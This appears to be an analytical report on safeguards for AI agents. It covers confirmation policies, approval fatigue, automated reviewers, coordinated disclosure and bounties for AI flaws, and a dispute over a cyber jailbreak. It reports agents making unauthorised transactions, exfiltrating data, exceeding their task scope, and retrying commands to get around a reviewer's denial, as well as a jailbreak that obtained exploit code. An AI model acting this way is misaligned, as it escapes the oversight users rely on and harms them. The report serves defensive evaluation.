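| Claude Code, Enterprise | Auto mode is off | The user |

### The confirmation policy test

A vendor can enforce a control in software or ask the model to carry it out. An agent with only read-only tools can't delete a file, no matter how thoroughly an attacker has fooled it. OpenAI's confirmation policy is a weaker control because it relies on the agent to follow instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. An attacker who hijacks the agent may get it to ignore those instructions.

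The GPT-6 Astra card describes a test of this policy in simulated workplaces with messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated access rights, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI measured how often the agent took harmful, unauthorised actions, with and without the policy. Users get the policy by default.

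| Misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

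The test measures unintended actions, not resistance to prompt injection. The agents made mistakes because the situation was confusing, and the results don't show whether either model would still ask for confirmation after an attacker hijacked it.

The policy made a large difference for Sol, especially with purchases, where the rate fell by about four-fifths. It made little difference overall for Astra, whose rate of data exfiltration (sending private data where it shouldn't go) rose slightly. That rise may well be chance, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, so readers can't check. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may often stop and ask even without the policy, which probably explains part of the small effect.

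The remaining exfiltration may also be hard to prevent with a confirmation policy. An agent can usually identify a purchase, but it may not detect that it is disclosing something. If it attaches the wrong one of two similar files without detecting the mistake, for example, it won't request confirmation. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, are consistent with this. With the policy, Terra's overall rate was 5.7%, almost twice Astra's, but its exfiltration rate was 4.6%, practically the same as Astra's.

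OpenAI said in its launch announcement for Astra that the model had produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal computer-use benchmark run during training. In the card's workplace test, Astra's rate was 82% lower than Sol's without the default policy and 62.5% lower with it. These figures don't contradict each other, since the tests may differ, but the 62.5% comes closest to what a user would gain by switching models with the policy on.

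### Permissions that change while an agent works

A dot may work for weeks, and its permissions can change during that time. OpenAI wrote a stricter confirmation policy for dots and added tests of how they handle such changes to the Astra card. In one test, something changed partway through a task, such as the user revoking a permission. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. The four cases they didn't handle correctly were ambiguous.

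Dots did less well in another test, where they had to work out the limits for themselves. Each dot completed a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task. What it was authorised to do often changed between tasks without anyone saying so. The dots went beyond a task's scope in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI classed these violations as moderate, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, and found no severe ones. But the rate rose with the number of intervening tasks, and a dot that works for months will handle far more than ten.

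People also tried to hijack dots. Early rounds exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed the policy in response. It says the remaining attacks typically need a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several surfaces. Telling a dot to handle everything and never ask therefore makes an attack easier, though OpenAI says its changes fixed the problems it had found, even in some scenarios where the user gave that instruction.

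### Whether people read approval prompts

Permission prompts only help if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. hyrax.dev cites Anthropic's data that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through permission prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but people can also reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention.

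Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding sessions and, at some point in each, replaced a routine permission request with one for a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Fatigue accounts for only part of the failure. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers missed most of them. Many may not have understood the commands, in which case showing fewer prompts wouldn't have helped them much. Paid testers may also take less care than people protecting their own files. And the testers were reviewing code commands, so the result may not apply to a prompt to approve a £400 payment to a named hotel, which anyone can understand.

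Suppose attackers hijack agents 100 times, and each time the agent needs approval before it can do harm. If users were as inattentive as the testers, about 86 attacks would go ahead. With a check as good as auto mode's classifier, about 11 would. If the agents lacked the harmful ability, none would. The real numbers would depend on the attacker, who can try to make a request look routine to a person or a classifier.

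### Why vendors replace the user with a second model

OpenAI gives similar reasons for automating approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system for Codex in which a separate agent decides whether to approve risky actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files but can't reach the network. Any action outside the sandbox needs approval.

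They argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because annoyed users look for ways to avoid them. Some switch to a mode with no restrictions. Others write rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. (One person had set Codex to always allow launching another copy of itself with the protections off.)

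The post illustrates the alternative with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user saw three prompts instead of 720, and could presumably give each one more attention.

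A high approval rate makes the product pleasant to use but doesn't show that it is safe, so OpenAI also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent went too far. It denied 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection, counting only actions that ran hostile code or sent out secrets or files. OpenAI reports in a footnote that the rate was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the misses weren't serious and that their researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

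They also say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer does not guarantee security. The reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and it depends on the working agent accepting its refusals. In a later test reported in the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried to.

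Independent evidence is less favourable to automatic approval. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 situations in running software systems where it was unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were made through file edits, which bypassed the classifier. Anthropic's 89% catch rate comes from a different kind of test, in which it planted a clearly dangerous command. OpenAI also found that the reviewer in dots did slightly worse when authorisation was ambiguous.

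A classifier can therefore be much better than a person at spotting an obviously dangerous command but still be poor at judging what the user wanted. Its mistakes are also easier to exploit at scale, because every customer has the same classifier, whereas users may react differently to the same suspicious prompt. Anthropic measured its 89% figure on planted commands, not against an adaptive attacker.

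Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer automation. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise adopters who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This incentive is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment with the testers, though it doesn't undermine the experiment.

Wu, Yang and colleagues propose a different kind of automation in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They argue that agents need permissions but that the conventional models for granting them don't suit software that acts by itself. They studied which factors influence people's decisions about sharing data and built these into a machine-learning system that manages permissions. This directly addresses what the user would want, which seems to be auto mode's weakest point. However, a system based on people's decisions could also learn their mistakes.

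### What a permission disclosure should state

Users need to know the defaults, what triggers a confirmation, how often confirmations fail and what they can undo. A vendor could put this in a few sentences for each product. An invented example for an email assistant might read:

> By default, the assistant reads your mail without asking. It asks before sending anything to an address you haven't written to before. It sent a message without asking in four of 1,000 tests with hostile emails. You can restore deleted mail for 30 days, but you can't recall sent mail.

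This would not help an attacker much, and it would give users more information than the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* that they are "always in control".

Vendors should describe when an agent asks for confirmation using rules that a user could check, such as "asks before sending to a new address" rather than "may ask before higher-risk actions". If a classifier decides when to ask, the vendor can instead give examples of actions that do and don't lead to a confirmation request. The vendor should also say whether software enforces the confirmation or the model is only following instructions, and whether a "read-only" tool can open any web address.

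A confirmation can fail because the agent doesn't ask or because the user approves something harmful. OpenAI's workplace results come closest to measuring the first failure, and Anthropic's experiment measured the second. Vendors should report both for the same product, along with the number of unnecessary prompts, because an agent could avoid the first failure entirely by asking about everything, which would wear out its users. They should also run the test with injected instructions, because an agent that reliably asks when a workplace task is confusing may not ask after an attacker has told it not to.

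Being able to undo an action matters most when the other controls have failed. If an action is hard to undo, OpenAI sensibly treats that as a reason for extra review, but users also need to know which actions are hard to undo and how long they have to reverse the others. They can easily misunderstand the settings that are supposed to help. For example, switching ChatGPT to "Always ask" after noticing a suspicious message leaves the email account connected. Disconnecting the account stops ChatGPT's future access but doesn't bring back anything it has already sent.

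## Software vulnerability disclosure and how AI flaws differ

Outsiders find many of the flaws in vendors' AI assistants, and someone then has to decide who should hear about each flaw and when. People in software security have argued about this for more than 30 years, and most large software companies now follow a similar routine. AI vendors have borrowed parts of it.

### From private report to public advisory

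Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious image can take over any computer that opens it in a certain photo program. Coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor.
2. The vendor triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
3. The vendor prepares a fix while both sides keep quiet.
4. The vendor releases the fix with a public advisory that tells users which versions to replace.
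5. The researcher publishes the technical details, either after the fix or when a deadline passes.

OpenAI has adopted most of this process for conventional security flaws. In its policy on public flaw records, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It asks researchers not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and afterwards agrees a publication timeline with them.

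Many flaws also get an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the system that developed around the list. A standard naming scheme for products lets a company check whether it uses the affected software, and a catalogue of weaknesses records what kind of mistake caused the flaw. MITRE lets some organisations issue identifiers for their own products and settles disputes.

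The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much damage a successful attack does. The score is less objective than it looks. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes manual scoring as resource-intensive and open to subjective interpretation, with a growing backlog of CVEs awaiting triage.

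### Why researchers set deadlines

In the early 1990s, a researcher who reported a flaw privately might wait years for a fix, because a vendor lost little by ignoring a problem that nobody else knew about. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. This embarrassed vendors into acting and let users defend themselves, but attackers learned about the flaw on the same day as the vendor.

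Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor a head start, but an unlimited one would bring back the original problem, so researchers added deadlines. In 2000 CERT's coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, set a deadline of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days since 2014. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team now normally waits 30 days after the fix before publishing details, so that users can install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to fix it. In 2025 the team also began announcing its reports within a week of making them, naming the product but giving no technical details.

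A fixed 90-day deadline spares the researcher a negotiation over each flaw, which the vendor would usually win. Vendors complain, sometimes rightly, that some fixes take longer.

### Flaws that nobody can completely fix

In ordinary software, a good fix removes the flaw, as when a programmer adds a missing check on the size of an image. Cattell and colleagues point out that to fix a flaw, an AI vendor may have to retrain the model, change its design or redefine its purpose. Even then, a variation on the attack may work. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

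Deadlines still make sense for such flaws, but they need adjusting. A deadline can push a vendor to build a defence even when only a partial one is possible. It does less to protect users, because the usual software process assumes they will have an update to install. Users of an email assistant that strangers can hijack may have no update, but they could disconnect their mailbox if they knew about the flaw. When the deadline passes, the researcher could therefore publish what the attack achieves and which permissions it needs, but keep the exact text of the attack private for longer. Chipmakers faced a similar problem with the Spectre processor flaws of 2018, which no update completely removed. Researchers published them anyway once the first defences were available.

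AI attacks may also work only some of the time. Cattell and colleagues note that people expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of a repeatable way past the filter is valuable. For the safety bounty it launched in March, OpenAI (2026) accepts a prompt injection only if it is "reproducible at least 50% of the time".

A threshold keeps the vendor from investigating attacks that succeeded only by chance, but this one is high. An attack that works 20% of the time would hijack about 200 assistants if someone sent it to 1,000 users, and OpenAI's rule would exclude it. The announcement also omits how many times a researcher has to try the attack, which matters for attacks near the threshold. With ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and qualifying, while one with a true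 rate of 60% has a 17% chance of falling short.

Checking the fix has the same difficulty. To show at 95% confidence that an attack now works less than 5% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail about 60 times in a row, and that result doesn't cover variations on the attack. Software practice can handle this if reports and advisories give the number of attempts and successes before and after the fix, and someone also tests variations.

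### Hosted models and rival models

CVE identifiers work poorly for hosted AI assistants. An administrator uses a CVE to find out whether an installed version has a flaw, but a vendor can change a hosted model overnight without giving it a new version number. After the change, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. OpenAI generally doesn't issue CVEs for flaws on its own servers, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. That leaves out much of what can go wrong when someone uses ChatGPT in a browser.

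OpenAI's approach is reasonable if the only purpose of a CVE is to get people to install updates. But users might also want to know that, for two months last spring, a stranger's email could have made their assistant leak their files. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't have to do anything. It issued CVE-2025-32711 for the Copilot email flaw, which Aim Labs found and reported in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. Version numbers don't work for hosted models, but a CVE record could instead give the dates between which the flaw worked.

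Reports of AI flaws also need more detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting these flaws. Developers told the researchers that a useful report identifies the model, its version, the user's location and whether they accessed it through a website, an API or another company's app. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

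An attack on one vendor's assistant may also work on its rivals', as many of the attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition did. A software flaw can likewise affect many vendors, because their products contain the same borrowed code, and CERT's coordination centre contacts all the vendors concerned. Those vendors can search their products for the faulty code, but nobody can tell which models a prompt will work on without trying it on them.

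If a vendor fixes a flaw in its own model and then publishes the details, it may expose its rivals' users. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. The usual disclosure process therefore needs to change so that all affected vendors hear about a flaw early and agree on one publication date.

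### When the vendor says it isn't a flaw

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can use to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An assistant that forwards a user's tax documents to a stranger clearly has such a weakness, but one that explains how to make a weapon may not, because the vendor's computers are working normally and nobody's data has leaked. The software definition therefore doesn't work for jailbreaks, and vendors have to say what their models should refuse before anyone can report a flaw.

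Even a detailed statement won't settle every case, because people can disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. In June 2026 the security expert Katie Moussouris examined the White House's report on the jailbreak that had led to export controls on Claude Fable 5. She told The Atlantic that Fable had refused to review insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code", after which they took some further manual steps (quoted in Willison, 2026). The government saw this behaviour as a dangerous flaw, but Moussouris considered it "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

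Such disputes predate chatbots. Cattell and colleagues describe an attack on Proofpoint's email filter in which researchers could build a copy of the filter's model from the scores it gave out. That attack received a CVE. Another team's attack, which bypassed Cylance's malware detector, received a warning note from CERT but no CVE.

CVSS has gaps as well. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) lists problems that the widely used version 3.1 cannot natively represent, such as requests that run up the victim's computing bill and agents that get stuck in loops of tool calls. Version 3.1 also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The newer version 4.0 is better suited to services with many customers. CVSS works tolerably for a hijacked assistant that leaks data (Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw at 9.3), but jailbreaks need a separate scale.

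### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) conducted the most thorough survey of vendors' disclosure rules, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from AI product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for disclosure policies. They found 168 policies and sorted the text of each into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection.

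The researchers split the relevant text of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers first labelled the same 100 passages independently. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). One of the two then labelled the rest.

The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors, more than a third. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% only gave a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often policies put some common types of AI flaw in or out of scope.

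| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that, of the few policies that take a position on these flaws, 71% include prompt injection and 27% include jailbreaks. Out of all 264 vendors, about 4% explicitly accept reports of prompt injection and 1% accept reports of jailbreaks. More vendors probably accept these reports in practice, because a vendor may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The vendor of the coding tool Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI. A study of policies also can't show how vendors treat the reports they receive.

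Vendors tend to accept flaws that their policies describe by what the attacker gains, such as someone else's data, and to reject those described by what the model says. The most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five, including Meta, objected that researchers couldn't reproduce such flaws consistently. Four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaw.

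Some of these reasons also apply to prompt injection, which is hard to reproduce and impossible to patch completely, yet most of the policies that mention it accept reports of it. Google gives a more specific reason for excluding jailbreaks, which is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason not to treat a jailbreak as an account security flaw, but it doesn't address the harm that a jailbreak may help the user do to someone else.

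Piao and colleagues studied policies up to August 2025, and some have since changed. They classed OpenAI among the vendors that directed reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. Seven months later, OpenAI began paying for reports of prompt injections.

### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI pays very different amounts for different kinds of flaws, through separate bounty programmes. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. The safety bounty, which covers prompt injection, pays up to $7,500, according to the reporter Tom Quinn. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology through a private programme (OpenAI, 2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a similar scheme at Anthropic.

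Google's AI bounty pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an assistant to do something its user didn't want. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the rates.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Silence until a fix |
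| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other AI abuse | $7,500 | Hijacks must work at least half the time; no jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants only, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None given in the announcement | Reports go through HackerOne |
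| Google, AI | Rogue actions, data theft, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Harmful content goes to another channel |

Google pays up to $15,000 for a way to steal data through an assistant, twice OpenAI's top safety reward. OpenAI says it may move reports between its safety and security programmes, so a prompt injection that exposes a conventional security flaw might earn much more. Still, a researcher with a month to spend would do better looking for a biology jailbreak than for a way to hijack a consumer's agent.

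Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft and Meta both actively invite reports about their AI products. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and has revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to change how it sets rewards. Meta lists factors that reduce a payment, such as an attack that gains only limited internal access.

Confidentiality affects the public more than payment does. In coordinated disclosure, researchers stay silent until the vendor has a fix or the deadline passes. A non-disclosure agreement may never expire, so the public might learn that someone bypassed the safeguards only if the vendor reveals it. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to keep the text of a biology jailbreak secret, but they could still publish how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long they took to respond to the successful attempts.

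AI vendors' ordinary security programmes are more open than their channels for reporting AI flaws. In Longpre and colleagues' survey, the main security channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allowed researchers to publish their findings eventually, and Anthropic's also accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content allowed neither publication nor anonymous reports.

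### Twenty-six days in the life of a Comet flaw

Brave's report on the flaw that exposed login codes in Perplexity's Comet browser includes a day-by-day record, which few other AI cases have in published form.

- On July 25, 2025, Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity.
- On July 27, Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix.
- On July 28, Brave retested, found the fix incomplete and sent more details.
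- On August 11, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish.
- On August 13, the flaw appeared in Brave's tests to be gone.
- On August 20, Brave published.

After publishing, Brave tested again, found that Comet was still open to this kind of attack, and reported it again.

Perplexity was quick by software standards, as vendors often use most of their 90 days. The process worked well until August 13, partly because Brave checked the first fix instead of relying on Perplexity's assurance. It then failed in a predictable way for a flaw with no clean fix. The original attack no longer worked in a test, so Brave treated the matter as closed, and the details became public while related attacks still worked. A longer retest with many variations might have caught this before August 20, but it would also have delayed the warning to Comet's users, who could have protected themselves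 by not asking the assistant to summarise strangers' pages.

### Protecting the people who look

Researchers who test a system without permission may break the law or the vendor's terms of service. Many software vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research.

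It was less clear whether any of this protected someone who got a chatbot to produce hate speech in order to study its safeguards. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that leading companies' terms of service prohibited such research and left researchers open to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbour in 67% of vendor disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of the rest.

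In January, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. These commitments cover only AI systems the company owns or controls.

This limit matters especially for agents. To test an email assistant, a researcher might plant a hidden instruction in a message that passes through a second company's mail service and directs the assistant to a third company's website. The assistant's vendor can authorise tests of its own product, but not of the other two companies' systems. OpenAI's safety bounty makes researchers responsible for complying with third parties' terms when they test agents' connections to outside tools.

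Vendors cannot authorise researchers to possess some kinds of material. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime, even if a model generated them, so a researcher who saves one as evidence when reporting a flaw may break the law. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

### Telling several vendors at once

Cattell and colleagues propose a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. A vendor would state in an extended model card what the model is for and what is out of scope, and any unexpected behaviour that departs from this statement would count as a flaw. If many people started using the model for something the vendor hadn't foreseen, the scope would widen to include it. Software would try to reproduce each reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

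The panel is the most useful part, because vendors now usually decide whether their own products have flaws. It would handle disputes about AI flaws as MITRE handles disputes about CVEs. But the vendor would still write the statement that the panel applies, so the panel would find few flaws in the product of a vendor that promised little. The panel would also need access to models that vendors keep on their own servers, and funding that gives the funder no influence over its decisions.

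Other proposals focus on getting reports to everyone who needs them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that sort reports by tag. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues have built a working tool for reporting AI flaws, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Existing forms have 7 to 53 fields, and someone whose attack works on four assistants may have to fill in four separate forms. FLARE-AI asks six required questions, adds others where relevant, and produces one machine-readable report. The researcher then chooses which developers, government agencies and flaw databases should receive it. Security researchers tested early versions by refiling flaws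 they had found before, which helped improve the form. Nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. Each recipient still has a copy, though. Software disclosure has had this problem too. Researchers told chipmakers about Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, in mid-2017, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. By then so many people were preparing fixes that outsiders had begun to work out what the flaws were, and publication came six days early.

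A shared date also means either waiting for the slowest vendor or leaving its users exposed. In software, a fixed deadline solves this by letting the slow vendor suffer the consequences, although its users suffer too. I expect the slowest vendor to be very slow with AI flaws, because more than a third of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample have no channel for receiving such reports.

Easier reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). SecurityWeek noted that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, has also paused new reports. A tool that sends each bad report to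 a dozen companies would multiply the work. OpenAI has instead tried paying more for reports that include a reliable demonstration of the flaw. A similar approach could work for FLARE-AI if recipients agreed to look first at reports that state how many times the attack was tried and how often it succeeded.

Vendors also disagree about what their models should refuse. A response that counts as a jailbreak in Claude might be an ordinary answer from Grok. If so, xAI would have nothing to fix and might see no reason to keep the report secret. Joint notification is easier to justify for prompt injection. No vendor wants its assistant to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and the attacks often work on several models, so vendors agree on what the flaw is and benefit from hearing about it early.

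## How to rate the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. At the time, there was no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks like the CVSS scale for software flaws. Anthropic and the think tank CNAS have since proposed ways to rate them, and the dispute is a good test of both proposals.

### The suspension of Fable 5

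Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

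Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

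According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique.

### What each side thought Amazon had found

On the day of the directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The jailbreak was to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without any bypass.

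On June 30, Anthropic added that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. By then, its tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that this was a borderline case involving routine defensive work. But Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable's classifiers should block, so the classifiers seem to have failed here, even though an attacker could have got the same code from other models.

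Officials took the finding far more seriously. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An administration official said other companies' models weren't such a threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access.

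Amazon didn't publicly confirm that it had tested Fable. It said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who thought Fable was working as intended, had read the report, which Anthropic gave her. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she said the researchers were trying to reach the underlying Mythos model and got output that someone could turn into exploit code in several stages. However, they had tried the technique only on known flaws and on flaws they had planted in code themselves. She called the government's response an overreaction based on a misreading of the paper, and said nobody could block the technique without making models worse at finding bugs. She was at least partly right about the last point, since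 Anthropic says its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic and the officials seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic compared Fable's output with what other models could produce. The officials' remarks suggest they were worried about the model behind the safeguards, because a request that gets through to Mythos with an easy target might also get through with a hard one. Amazon's tests can't show whether it would. Testers could find out by using the same technique on difficult flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and counting how many Fable finds. Neither Anthropic's posts nor Moussouris's description of the report mentions such a test.

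The fix also suggests that the issue was access to Mythos rather than the output. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had already shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The government still lifted the controls, which would be odd if the output had been the danger.

### What outsiders could check

The public had to judge the finding from summaries by interested parties. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic later named the models it had compared with Fable, but its post doesn't include the prompts, the outputs or the number of attempts. Outsiders could ask another model to fix flawed code, but without Amazon's test cases they couldn't tell whether it had matched Fable, and they couldn't try Fable itself while it was offline.

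Moussouris was the best outside source, although Anthropic had chosen her to read the report. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it concerns the safeguards in general, so readers can't use it to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Amazon could have helped by naming the flaws it had used, which were already public, so that outsiders could repeat the comparison on other models.

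### Four axes and two rules

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders access to Mythos. It published a fuller draft after Fable's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

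- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, that could have severe consequences. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
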